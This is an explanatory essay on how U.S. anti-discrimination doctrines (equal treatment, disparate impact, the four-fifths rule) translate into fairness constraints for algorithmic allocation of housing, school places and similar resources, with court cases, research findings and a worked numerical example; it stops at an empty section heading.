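# Equal treatment and disparate impact as sources of fairness constraints in algorithmic resource allocation

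## What the law forbids and what an allocation algorithm decides

Algorithmic resource allocation uses a computed rule to decide who receives a resource when there is too little for everyone who applies. Cities use such rules to rank applicants for subsidised housing, school districts to assign places, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and banks to approve loans. The designers usually aim first to do as much good as possible with a fixed supply. Many then add a fairness constraint, a condition that every acceptable allocation must meet, even if another allocation would do more good. Two of the most common constraints come from American discrimination law. Equal treatment becomes a limit on the information the algorithm may use, and disparate impact becomes a limit on how much results may differ between groups.

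Lawyers argued over both ideas for decades before anyone wrote them as formulas, and judges attached conditions that a formula easily drops.

### Whom the law binds

American discrimination law has a constitutional layer and a statutory one. The constitutional layer is the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying any person the equal protection of the laws. It binds only government, so a city housing office has to comply with it but a private landlord, bank or employer does not. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court described the Clause's central purpose as preventing "official conduct" that discriminates by race, and added that the Fifth Amendment puts a matching duty on the federal government.

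Congress extended anti-discrimination law to private bodies by statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and since 1972 it has applied to government employers as well as private ones. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale and rental of homes by individuals, businesses, charities and public authorities. Title VI of the 1964 Act applies to any programme, public or private, that receives federal funds, which includes most hospitals, universities and school districts. Each statute has its own list of protected attributes, the characteristics on which it forbids discrimination, and all three include race.

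One allocation can fall under several of these laws. A city that hands out subsidised homes must comply with the Equal Protection Clause because it is a government, the Fair Housing Act because it is allocating housing, and Title VI if federal money pays for any of the homes. These laws do not all forbid the same thing, so a designer has to establish which ones apply.

### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as when a landlord turns away tenants because they are black. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without justification. A plaintiff can prove disparate impact without showing that anyone meant harm. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over a fire department's promotion exams, the U.S. Supreme Court found both prohibitions in the text of Title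 VII.

The second idea, disparate impact, came from a dispute at Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, which had 95 employees, 14 of them black. Until 1965 the company restricted black workers to the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the four departments where only white people worked. It then dropped the racial restriction but required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires in the better-paid departments.

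The same requirements applied to everyone, but their effects differed by race. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. It also cited another case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Neither pair of figures describes Duke Power's own applicants, but the Court accepted rough evidence about the population at large. An allocation algorithm normally leaves a record of every applicant and every result, so anyone with that record can calculate the gap exactly.

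The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate with its new requirements. The justices did not disturb that finding, but they still ruled against the company. They held that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives, so a requirement that shuts out black workers must be shown to relate to the job. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the requirements because it thought they would generally improve the workforce, without studying whether they predicted good work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule continued to earn promotions without a diploma.

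People who borrow from *Griggs* often forget that the opinion also says Title VII gives nobody a right to a job for belonging to a minority. The statute bans preference for any group, "minority or majority", and requires employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". On this reading, unequal results are a reason to inspect the barrier but do not entitle the group to a share.

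Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court held that the Constitution does not impose the same rule. Recruits to the Washington, D.C. police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a verbal exam used throughout the federal service, and black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. An appeals court applied the reasoning of the Duke Power case and held that this disparity was enough to establish a constitutional violation, since the police had not shown that the test measured job performance. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a neutral law does not violate equal protection solely because it burdens one race more than another. The challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose.

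Impact still matters as evidence of purpose. If a county's juries never include a black citizen, chance and neutral procedure soon become implausible explanations. In the police case, the other evidence pointed away from a racial purpose because the department had worked to recruit black officers and 44% of its recent recruits were black. A disparity alone also does not trigger strict scrutiny, the constitutional test that requires a racial classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

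The majority gave two arguments for this. The first is that a white applicant who failed Test 21 could not complain that the test denied him equal protection, so it is hard to see how a black applicant who failed the same test could. This persuades only someone who already thinks of equality as a relation between individuals taking the same test, and the dispute is over whether groups also have a claim. The second argument is practical and a good deal stronger. A constitutional ban on unjustified impact would put in doubt "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes", because almost any of them may weigh more heavily on poorer groups. The same holds for nearly every formula that distributes public goods by income, household size or address. The Court therefore left it to legislatures to extend the impact rule to new fields.

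### A case about allocation

Until 2015 the Supreme Court had not decided whether Congress had done so for housing, although nine federal appeals courts had already said yes. The case that settled the question concerned tax credits for developers who build low-income housing. The federal government gives each state a limited supply of these credits. In Texas a state department allocates them with a simple algorithm, a points system that scores developers' applications on such things as the financial soundness of the project and the income of the future tenants.

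A Dallas charity, the Inclusive Communities Project, argued that the department was keeping the city segregated by approving too many projects in mostly black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. According to its figures, from 1999 to 2008 the department approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units (excluding housing for the elderly) in areas less than 10% white, and for 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. Within Dallas, 92.29% of the units built with the credits were in census tracts where white residents were a minority. The trial judge ruled for the charity and, without setting racial targets, ordered changes to the criteria, such as extra points for sites near good schools and the exclusion of sites near landfills.

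In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The majority relied on the wording of the Act, which makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Justice Kennedy wrote that the quoted phrase refers to the result of an action, not the state of mind behind it. Justice Thomas, in dissent, objected to the precedent behind the ruling. He argued that the Duke Power decision had replaced what Congress enacted with a federal agency's preferences, and that the Court should not extend the mistake to another statute.

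The charity won on the point of law, but the right it gained was narrow. Kennedy wrote that a claim fails if the plaintiff cannot identify the policy that caused the disparity, and that housing authorities must have room to explain the interests their policies serve. Remedies should be race-neutral where possible. All these limits reflect a worry that if a statistical gap alone could establish liability, authorities would protect themselves with racial quotas, which raise constitutional problems of their own.

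Kennedy also doubted whether anyone could say if it is discriminatory to build low-income housing in a run-down inner-city neighbourhood instead of a suburb, or the other way round. The two approval rates describe housing units grouped by neighbourhood, not people grouped by race, and the alleged injury to black families was the *higher* rate in black neighbourhoods. A programmer who wanted to equalise the rates would first have to decide whose rates to equalise and whether a higher rate was better. The answer is obvious in the simplest examples of allocation, but it was central to the dispute in Dallas.

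### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The procedure for testing such a claim matters more for algorithms than any single verdict, because it is what the constraints imitate. In *Inclusive Communities* the Court described the version that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote into its regulations in 2013:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. If something other than the defendant's policy produced the disparity, the claim ends there.
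2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Title VII has nearly the same sequence. At the second step, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and at the third, the plaintiff must show that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative. HUD (2026) has proposed to delete its own regulation and leave the question to the courts, as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact.

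The outcome of a case can depend on who carries the burden of proof at the third step. The Texas department lost at trial because the judge required it to prove that no less discriminatory way of awarding the credits existed. The appeals court reversed because HUD's rule required the charity to find one. A points system has practically endless alternatives, since every change to a weight creates a new one. Proving by hand that none of them is better would be close to impossible, while finding a single good one is manageable.

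### The allocation problem

An allocation algorithm's task is much narrower than a court's. It takes a list of applicants and returns each applicant's chance of receiving the resource. A precise statement of the problem has four parts.

Each applicant *i* has features, which are whatever the city has on record: income, health, household size, nights spent in a shelter. From the features the city estimates a benefit *bᵢ*, the difference the resource would make to that person. For housing this could be

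*bᵢ* = (chance of staying housed with a home from the city) − (chance of staying housed without one).

This number has to be an estimate. Nobody can watch the same person both receive a home and go without, so the city works it out from earlier applicants with similar features, some of whom received homes and some of whom did not. The third ingredient is the capacity *K*, the number of units available. The fourth is the policy, which gives each applicant a probability *pᵢ* of receiving a unit. A probability of 1 means a certain home, 0 means none, and anything in between means a lottery. With *n* applicants, the city's problem is to choose the probabilities so as to

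maximise *p₁b₁* + *p₂b₂* + … + *pₙbₙ*

subject to *p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ* ≤ *K*, with every *pᵢ* between 0 and 1.

The city maximizes total estimated benefit by ranking applicants by their estimated benefit, working down the list until the units run out, and drawing lots if several people tie for the last unit. Suppose another policy gives a home to a person who would gain 0.30 while a person who would gain 0.50 goes without. Moving the home from the first person to the second raises the total by 0.20. The city can repeat such swaps until none are left, at which point the allocation matches the ranking.

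A hypothetical city has 100 homes and 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, which differ in a protected attribute. A home raises each applicant's probability of staying housed by 0.50, 0.40 or 0.30. An applicant who gains 0.50 might go from 0.35 to 0.85. Assuming the city has estimated these gains correctly, the applicants divide as follows.

| Gain from a home | Group A | Group B | Total |
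|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 335 | 835 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Exactly 100 people are in the top class, so the best policy gives homes to them and no one else. That houses 75 people from group A and 25 from group B. The expected gain is 100 × 0.50 = 50, so about 50 more people stay housed than would without the programme. A plain lottery, with *pᵢ* = 0.1 for everyone, would on average give 60 homes to group A and 40 to group B, but the expected gain would fall to about 33 because most of the homes would go to people in the bottom class.

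The allocation rate of a group is the share of its applicants who receive the resource. Under the ranking it is 75/600 = 12.5% for group A and 25/400 = 6.25% for group B. An applicant from B therefore has half the chance of an applicant from A, far below the four-fifths ratio that US enforcement agencies have used as a rule of thumb to flag a disparity. The city ranked people by what they stood to gain, without considering their group, but the top class contains one in eight members of A and one in sixteen members of B. As in the Duke Power case, a criterion that ignores group membership produces a disparity, but the city's criterion is obviously connected to the programme's purpose, while Duke Power's diploma rule was not.

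A designer troubled by the gap can add fairness constraints to the problem, and each part of them has a counterpart in the law. The ban on using group membership as an input corresponds to the prohibition of disparate treatment, which is separate from the three steps. The comparison of the two allocation rates corresponds to the disparity in step one, and the largest gap the designer will tolerate corresponds to a court's judgement that a disparity is big enough to need explaining. Step one also requires causation, but the constraints have no term for it. The rates follow arithmetically from the policy, so the formula attributes the entire gap to the policy, including any part that the city did nothing to create.

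Step two, the justification, is reflected in the choice of what to maximise and in any decision to compare only people who are alike on an accepted factor such as need. In court, a defendant may still win by justifying a large disparity after it has been shown, whereas the optimisation problem rules out any policy with a gap above the tolerance, however good the reason for it. Step three corresponds to the computer's search through the alternatives, except that a plaintiff holds the city's legitimate aim fixed and looks for a policy with a smaller disparity, while the algorithm holds the permitted disparity fixed and searches for the policy that achieves most of the aim.

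## Equal treatment as a limit on what the algorithm may look at

Computer scientists and economists have formalized equal treatment in at least three ways, and a policy can satisfy one definition while violating another. All three definitions compare applicants with one another and do not depend on how many homes each group receives.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula describes a group-blind policy. Write *x* for what the city has on record about an applicant apart from the protected attribute, such as income, health and household size. A policy is group-blind if changing an applicant's group, and nothing else, never changes the chance of a home:

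*p*(*x*, A) = *p*(*x*, B) for every *x*.

The hypothetical city's ranking satisfies equal treatment only if the city also ignored group membership when it estimated each applicant's gain. Deleting the group column from the final ranking achieves little if the model that estimates the gains still uses that column.

Economists more often ask for *equal treatment of equals*, which requires *pᵢ* = *pⱼ* whenever *xᵢ* = *xⱼ*. Because *x* leaves out the protected attribute, this condition is stricter than group-blindness. A city that breaks ties by file number, for example, ignores group membership but still gives identical applicants different chances. Some versions of the condition are looser about who counts as equal. *A Simple Method for School Choice Lotteries* (Okumura, 2026) sorts students into groups of equals, whose members rank the schools in the same order and have the same priority at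 every school. Members of the same group must have the same chance of getting into each school. But a minority student and a majority student can be placed in different groups even if their preferences and priorities match, so a district can satisfy the condition while treating them differently.

Okumura achieves equal treatment by taking an existing assignment, pooling the places that a group of equals received, and redrawing them at random within the group. Each student's chance of a school then becomes the average of the group's chances. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (2026) derives a wider requirement for lotteries over houses. If several people have some chance of a house and agree on which other houses are better and which are worse, they must have equal chances of it, even if they otherwise rank the houses differently.

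A lottery among applicants with the same expected gain does not reduce the total benefit. Suppose the hypothetical city finds 30 more homes. The 100 applicants who gain 0.50 already have homes, so the new ones go to 30 of the 65 who gain 0.40. The total expected gain rises by 30 × 0.40 = 12 whichever 30 are chosen, and a lottery gives each of the 65 a chance of 30/65, about 46%.

Allocating by file number would produce the same total as a lottery, so the case for a lottery needs a different basis. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, take theirs from the philosopher John Broome, who held that people can have a claim to a good, meaning that fairness requires them to get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them outright overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives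 both a chance. Broome also argued that a person with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. Jain and colleagues therefore propose weighted lotteries, in which a person's chance in each round is the strength of that person's claim divided by the total strength of the claims still remaining.

If the hypothetical city took that second step and set chances in proportion to gain, applicants in the top class would have a chance of about 15% and those in the bottom class about 9%. The expected gain would fall from 50 to about 34, barely better than the plain lottery's 33. The argument is stronger for near-ties, because estimates are rough. In one census dataset that Jain and colleagues cite, 95% of people have a recorded profile found among both high and low earners. A difference of 0.01 in estimated gain may well be noise, so a city could reasonably draw lots between applicants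 that close together.

Identical applicants can also be treated differently because of when they arrive. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, designed a housing policy for Los Angeles County, which has far fewer permanent housing units than homeless people. One option was to wait for a batch of people and homes to build up and then compute the best match. Two people with the same features might then receive different recommendations because they arrived in different batches, which policymakers would find hard to defend. Tang and colleagues instead assign each person to a queue for one type of help based on their features, so people with the same features join the same queue, though those who joined earlier are still housed earlier.

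Both formulas say nothing about people who are almost alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require similar people to have similar chances. Their condition is *D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), where *d* measures how different two people are for the task at hand and *D* how different their chances are. For a resource that a person either gets or does not get, one version of this reduces to

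|*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*| ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*).

At a distance of 0 the two people must have the same chance, and at a distance of 1 any difference is allowed.

The effect of the constraint then depends on *d*. Suppose the hypothetical city defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their gains. Chances in neighbouring classes may then differ by at most 0.10, and the best permitted policy gives the three classes chances of about 27%, 17% and 7%. The expected gain falls to about 37. If the city multiplies all the distances by ten, neighbouring classes are 1 apart and the original ranking is allowed again. Both measures put the applicants in the same order, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one to the other.

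Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the measure of similarity is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation should propose a measure, publish it and keep revising it. They think machine learning might supply distances between people in the same group, but that comparisons across groups, which are the disputed ones, may need human insight. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to another proposal, a human arbiter, who would still have to justify a measure. The approach can also conflict with group-blindness. For example, some colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, and Dwork and colleagues treat this as a legitimate adjustment to the measure.

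### What *Manhart* compares

An employer accused of treating individuals unequally may argue that it treats men and women fairly as groups. The Supreme Court considered this defense in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's Department of Water and Power, which employed about 2,000 women and 10,000 men, paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women live longer on average and so cost the fund more, the department deducted 14.84% more from their pay. One woman contributed $18,171.40, including interest, while a similar man would have contributed $12,843.53.

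Nobody disputed that women live longer than men on average, but the Court still found sex discrimination, because Title VII protects "any individual" and many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and got nothing in return. The Court asked whether the department would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". This test puts the formula for a group-blind policy into words.

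Chief Justice Burger's dissent is hard to dismiss. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but it cannot find out when she will die, so Burger argued that using the average for her sex treats her as individually as possible. The majority replied that healthy workers already subsidise sick ones in group insurance, and that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. It also said that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, yet nobody could reasonably read Title VII to permit different take-home pay by race.

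Like the pension fund in *Manhart*, designers of allocation algorithms usually rely on the average result among similar people. *Manhart* forbids an employer to sort people by sex before taking the average, but it does not forbid the average itself. It therefore supports group-blindness without creating a general right to individual assessment. The Court also declined to make each group's contributions match its benefits. Men might object that equal contributions favour women, who collect for longer on average, but in the Court's view even a neutral practice will have "*some* disproportionate impact on one group or another".

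### Proxies and missing information

Taking sex out of the pension formula was easy because the department had used no other feature. Allocation algorithms use many features, and some are proxies, meaning permitted features that carry information about the protected attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of location, which can reveal ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated. Dwork and colleagues note that deleting a man's stated sexual preference from his Facebook profile does little to hide it, since his friends' profiles may reveal it. A feature can be a proxy without the designer or the user knowing.

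A gap can persist even without proxies, as in the hypothetical city, where the ranking uses only correct estimates of gain. Blindness can also leave the group with the greater need worse off. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in an American health survey, assuming that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model limited to age and body mass index estimated a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with an index of 21.5, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimated 1.9%, when the true figure was 1.3%. Under the blind model, nearly 14% of all Asian patients would have benefited from screening but fell below the threshold, while about 9% of all white patients were above it even though screening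 was not worthwhile for them.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that diabetes screening is not scarce. If the number of tests were fixed, the harm could be greater, because each patient whose risk the model overstated could take a test from someone who needed it more. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports a similar pattern for another diabetes model. When that model left out ethnicity, it underestimated Asian patients' risk and benefited them less. Some theorists have also proved that using group status can narrow gaps in outcomes.

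The accuracy lost by ignoring a protected trait depends on what other data is available. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested formulas for lung function in UK Biobank, a large British health database. When a formula included height, adding race cut the average error for Black people by 47.4%. Once the formula also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race cut the error by only 24.8%. In an American survey, the reduction from adding race fell from 29.5% to 0.9%, then rose to 10.7% when immigration status was included. Race had partly been a proxy for body proportions and life history. A designer who wants a blind policy can therefore often lose less accuracy by collecting better data, though some of the new features will themselves be proxies for the protected trait.

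Leaving race out can also commit a designer to a view about why groups differ. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, and doctors have been reconsidering the practice since 2019. One alternative in lung testing is a race-averaged equation, which sets the same expected result for Black and white patients of the same build. By the paper's calculation, using this equation on American survey data from 2007 to 2012 is equivalent to assuming that social conditions caused 62% of the gap in test results between the two groups. Nobody chose that figure, and a doctor who thinks the true share is 20% or 90% has good reason to object to the equation.

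### Using the attribute only in training

Some designers want a group-blind policy that also keeps the gap between groups' selection rates small. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied a family of methods intended to achieve both. During training, these methods use each person's group to measure the gap, and search for a scoring rule that predicts past decisions well while keeping the gap small. The finished rule does not take group as an input, so it is formally group-blind.

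To show what can go wrong, they invented 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. In the data, past hiring depended only on experience, and a candidate with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so employers had hired men at a much higher rate. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average among women.

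The researchers trained a rule on 70% of the applicants and tested it on the rest. The rule nearly equalised the hiring rates, with women's at about 105% of men's, by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the old criteria would have favoured, because their hair was short, and hired several less experienced men because theirs was long.

A rule that cannot use sex can raise women's hiring rate only by rewarding a trait that is more common among women. Hair length works well for this because it strongly predicts sex but is irrelevant to the job. Rewarding long hair helps long-haired candidates of both sexes, so it changes the ranking *within* each sex. If the features reveal sex completely, a method that uses sex only in training can reproduce any openly sex-based rule by first inferring each person's sex. Lipton and colleagues argue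 that such a rule deserves as much legal suspicion as the open version.

They found the same effect in real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. Men's and women's admission rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex poorly. A model that guessed sex from them scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the training-only method moved 43 students from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose records resembled those of male applicants.

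On the same data, the training-only method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Group-specific cut-offs, which set different required scores for men and women, raised it to 78.3% at equal accuracy. They could make the rates almost equal while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues also proved that, once the number of people selected from each group is fixed, no blind rule can be more accurate than cut-offs that select the highest-scoring members of each group.

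The hair example might look rigged, but Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that the problem is built into the task. They looked for the most accurate blind score whose distribution is the same in two groups. That score depends on two things: the ordinary prediction for a person with features *x*, and a quantity proportional to

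P(A | *x*)/P(A) − P(B | *x*)/P(B).

The first fraction compares the chance that someone with these features belongs to group A with the chance that a random applicant does, and the second does the same for group B. The difference estimates group membership and is positive for people whose features are more typical of A than of B. Divol and Gaucher also showed that the best blind score can change the original order of candidates, whereas the best score that uses group membership openly keeps that order within each group.

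*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) observes that a training-only method for graduate admissions may also favour sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise those more men have chosen, such as machine learning. Women who apply to work in the male-dominated fields would then be worse off. The loss of accuracy also grows as the permitted gap shrinks. In the simulations of *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), blind and group-aware rules made similar errors when the permitted gap was large, but as it shrank, the blind rule's errors rose sharply while the group-aware rule's stayed fairly stable.

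### Blind rules when little is available

Scarcity can widen the gap that a blind rule leaves. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, considered two groups whose true scores follow bell curves of the same width, with group A's average higher by Δ. Everyone above a cut-off *t* receives the resource, whatever their group. When the cut-off is high, group A's allocation rate divided by group B's grows roughly in proportion to

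exp(*t* × *ρ* × Δ),

where *ρ* runs from 0 for a score that is pure noise to 1 for a perfectly accurate one. Scarcity raises *t*, so it multiplies the effect of accuracy.

In their simulation the averages are 0.8 and 0.3. With a perfect score and enough of the resource for half the population, the formula for a bell curve implies that group A receives it at about 1.5 times group B's rate. With enough for one person in a hundred, the ratio rises to about 3.9. A much less accurate score, with *ρ* = 0.2, would lower this second ratio to about 1.3.

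The hypothetical city shows the same pattern. With 165 homes, the ranking would house everyone in the top two classes, which is 16.7% of group A and 16.25% of group B. With 100 homes, it would house 12.5% of group A and 6.25% of group B. The criterion is the same in both cases, and the gap appears only because the cut-off for 100 homes falls where group A has most of the candidates.

Moon and colleagues found that the ratio also rose with scarcity in records of 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. They tested the effect of accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores, so they did not observe an agency replacing a poor model with a better one. A larger ratio is not always bad for the disadvantaged group. Black cancer patients had higher predicted mortality, and a stricter cut-off gave them a larger advantage in the ranking.

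Noise in a score acts as a hidden lottery, and better data removes that noise. A city that values the randomness should hold an open lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores instead of keeping a bad model, because applicants can check the odds of an open lottery.

### The case for blindness

Blindness is still defensible. In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, Keswani and Celis criticize it but grant that it is simple to explain and politically attractive, and they credit it with ending much open discrimination in schools, jobs, housing and lending. Where the main danger is an official who would use race to exclude people, withholding information about race from that official is an obvious remedy. Blindness is also easy to audit, since an inspector can check whether the data include a column for race. Judging whether a group-based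 adjustment is the right size takes a statistician, and the answer will probably be disputed.

A formula that ignores group membership is also legally safer. A public body that includes race in its formula invites strict scrutiny, and the legality of group-aware corrections is contested. Leaving group membership out avoids the most direct legal challenge, though the formula can still produce a disparate impact.

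The argument from respect for individuals is the hardest to weigh. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who document the harm of race-blind formulas in medicine, accept that formulas that include race may encourage a belief in innate racial differences, and that some people think it wrong in itself to judge anyone by group membership. The economist Charles Manski has replied that a predictor needs only a statistical association with the outcome, whatever its cause. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out his reply alongside the opposing view that "race is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal". Manski is right about prediction, but his opponents are concerned with what a public institution should say to people about race, and greater accuracy does not resolve that concern.

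Keswani and Celis object that a neutral rule can ignore advantages built up over generations and make the resulting inequality look legitimate. This is a good reason not to treat blindness as sufficient, but it does not weaken the argument from respect. The training-only methods are harder to defend on either ground. They appear blind but rank a woman partly by how closely she resembles other women, so the woman with 12 years' experience and short hair is treated neither as an individual nor as a member of the group the method was supposed to help.

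## Disparate impact as a limit on the ratio between groups

A ranking that ignores group membership can still house one group at half the rate of another, as in the hypothetical city. Designers who want to limit such a gap often set a minimum for the impact ratio, which is the lower group allocation rate divided by the higher one. The minimum is usually 0.8, a number from a rule of thumb that American officials devised to decide which employers to examine more closely.

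### The four-fifths rule

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California published in 1972. Its drafters wanted a proper statistical test but knew that the enforcement staff could not carry one out. By one participant's account, some drafters wanted a threshold of 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. Watkins and Chen found no official justification for that figure.

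In 1978 four federal agencies wrote the rule into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to find the serious cases. In a published Q&A on the Guidelines, the agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. In the hypothetical city, the rates are 12.5% for group A and 6.25% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths threshold. To meet the threshold, the city would have to give group B at least 35 of its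 100 homes, which would make the rates 10.8% and 8.75% and the ratio 0.81.

If there are more than two groups, the inspector compares each one with the group that has the highest rate. Suppose an employer hires 20% of applicants from one group, 17% from another and 15% from a third. The third group's rate is 88% of the second's but only 75% of the first's, so the employer fails.

The word "generally" allows for several exceptions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. For example, an employer known for turning black applicants away may receive so few applications from them that its ratio stays above 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has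 brought in unusual applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere.

A ratio below 0.8 can lead to an expensive validation study. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. They do not require such a study where there is no adverse impact. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, an employer has to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the kind of study. An employer near the threshold therefore has good reason to care whether its ratio falls below 0.8, even though the agencies never meant that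 figure as the legal test.

The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main reason was that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The EEOC is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the agency planned a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

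Even if the Guidelines were withdrawn, private plaintiffs could still sue for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII itself in 1991. The EEOC has also stated that its decision would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. The rule of thumb never bound the courts. As the EEOC acknowledges in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, Title VII lets it issue regulations with the force of law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

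### Small numbers and large ones

The impact ratio does not show how many people it describes. Suppose the hypothetical city had only a tenth as many applicants and homes, with 60 applicants from group A, 40 from group B and 10 homes. Giving six homes to A and four to B would produce equal rates of 10% and a ratio of 1. Moving one home from B to A would cut the ratio to 0.64, a clear failure.

A significance test compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. If *r* is the allocation rate for all applicants together and *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of applicants in each group, the standard error of the gap is

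√[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B)].

In the full-sized city, *r* is 0.1 and the standard error is √[0.1 × 0.9 × (1/600 + 1/400)], or about 1.94 percentage points. The gap of 6.25 points is about 3.2 standard errors, and statisticians usually call a gap significant when it exceeds about two standard errors. A lottery among all 1,000 applicants would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 800 draws. With a tenth of the applicants and the same two rates, the standard error rises to about 6.1 points, so the gap is about 1.0 standard error. A lottery would produce a gap that large almost a third of the time.

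With very large numbers, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the city had 100,000 applicants and housed 10.2% of group A and 9.7% of group B, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. The impact ratio would be 0.95, and few people would think the difference justified a lawsuit. Under the Guidelines, whether a small difference counts depends on its practical as well as its statistical significance.

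The result of such a test needs careful interpretation when an algorithm makes the decisions, because the city knows exactly which applicants it housed and why, and did not choose them by lot. A gap of 3.2 standard errors is reason to expect a similar gap among the next thousand applicants if they resemble these ones, while a gap of 1.0 leaves that uncertain. Neither result changes anything for the people the city has already refused.

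Watkins and Chen report that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, partly because the tests are more consistent. One federal court held that an employer could not defeat a claim just by showing that it met the four-fifths rule. The choice of test can matter because two standard ones, the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, occasionally disagree. A plaintiff also has to choose a suitable comparison population.

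Most of this disappeared when the rule became a formula. A required ratio of at least 0.8, with no allowance for small numbers, is strictest where the evidence is weakest. In the small city with ten homes, the only split that passes is six for A and four for B, because a seven–three split gives a ratio of 0.64 and a five–five split gives 0.67. Under the Guidelines, an official should be lenient in this case.

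### Three ways to write the limit

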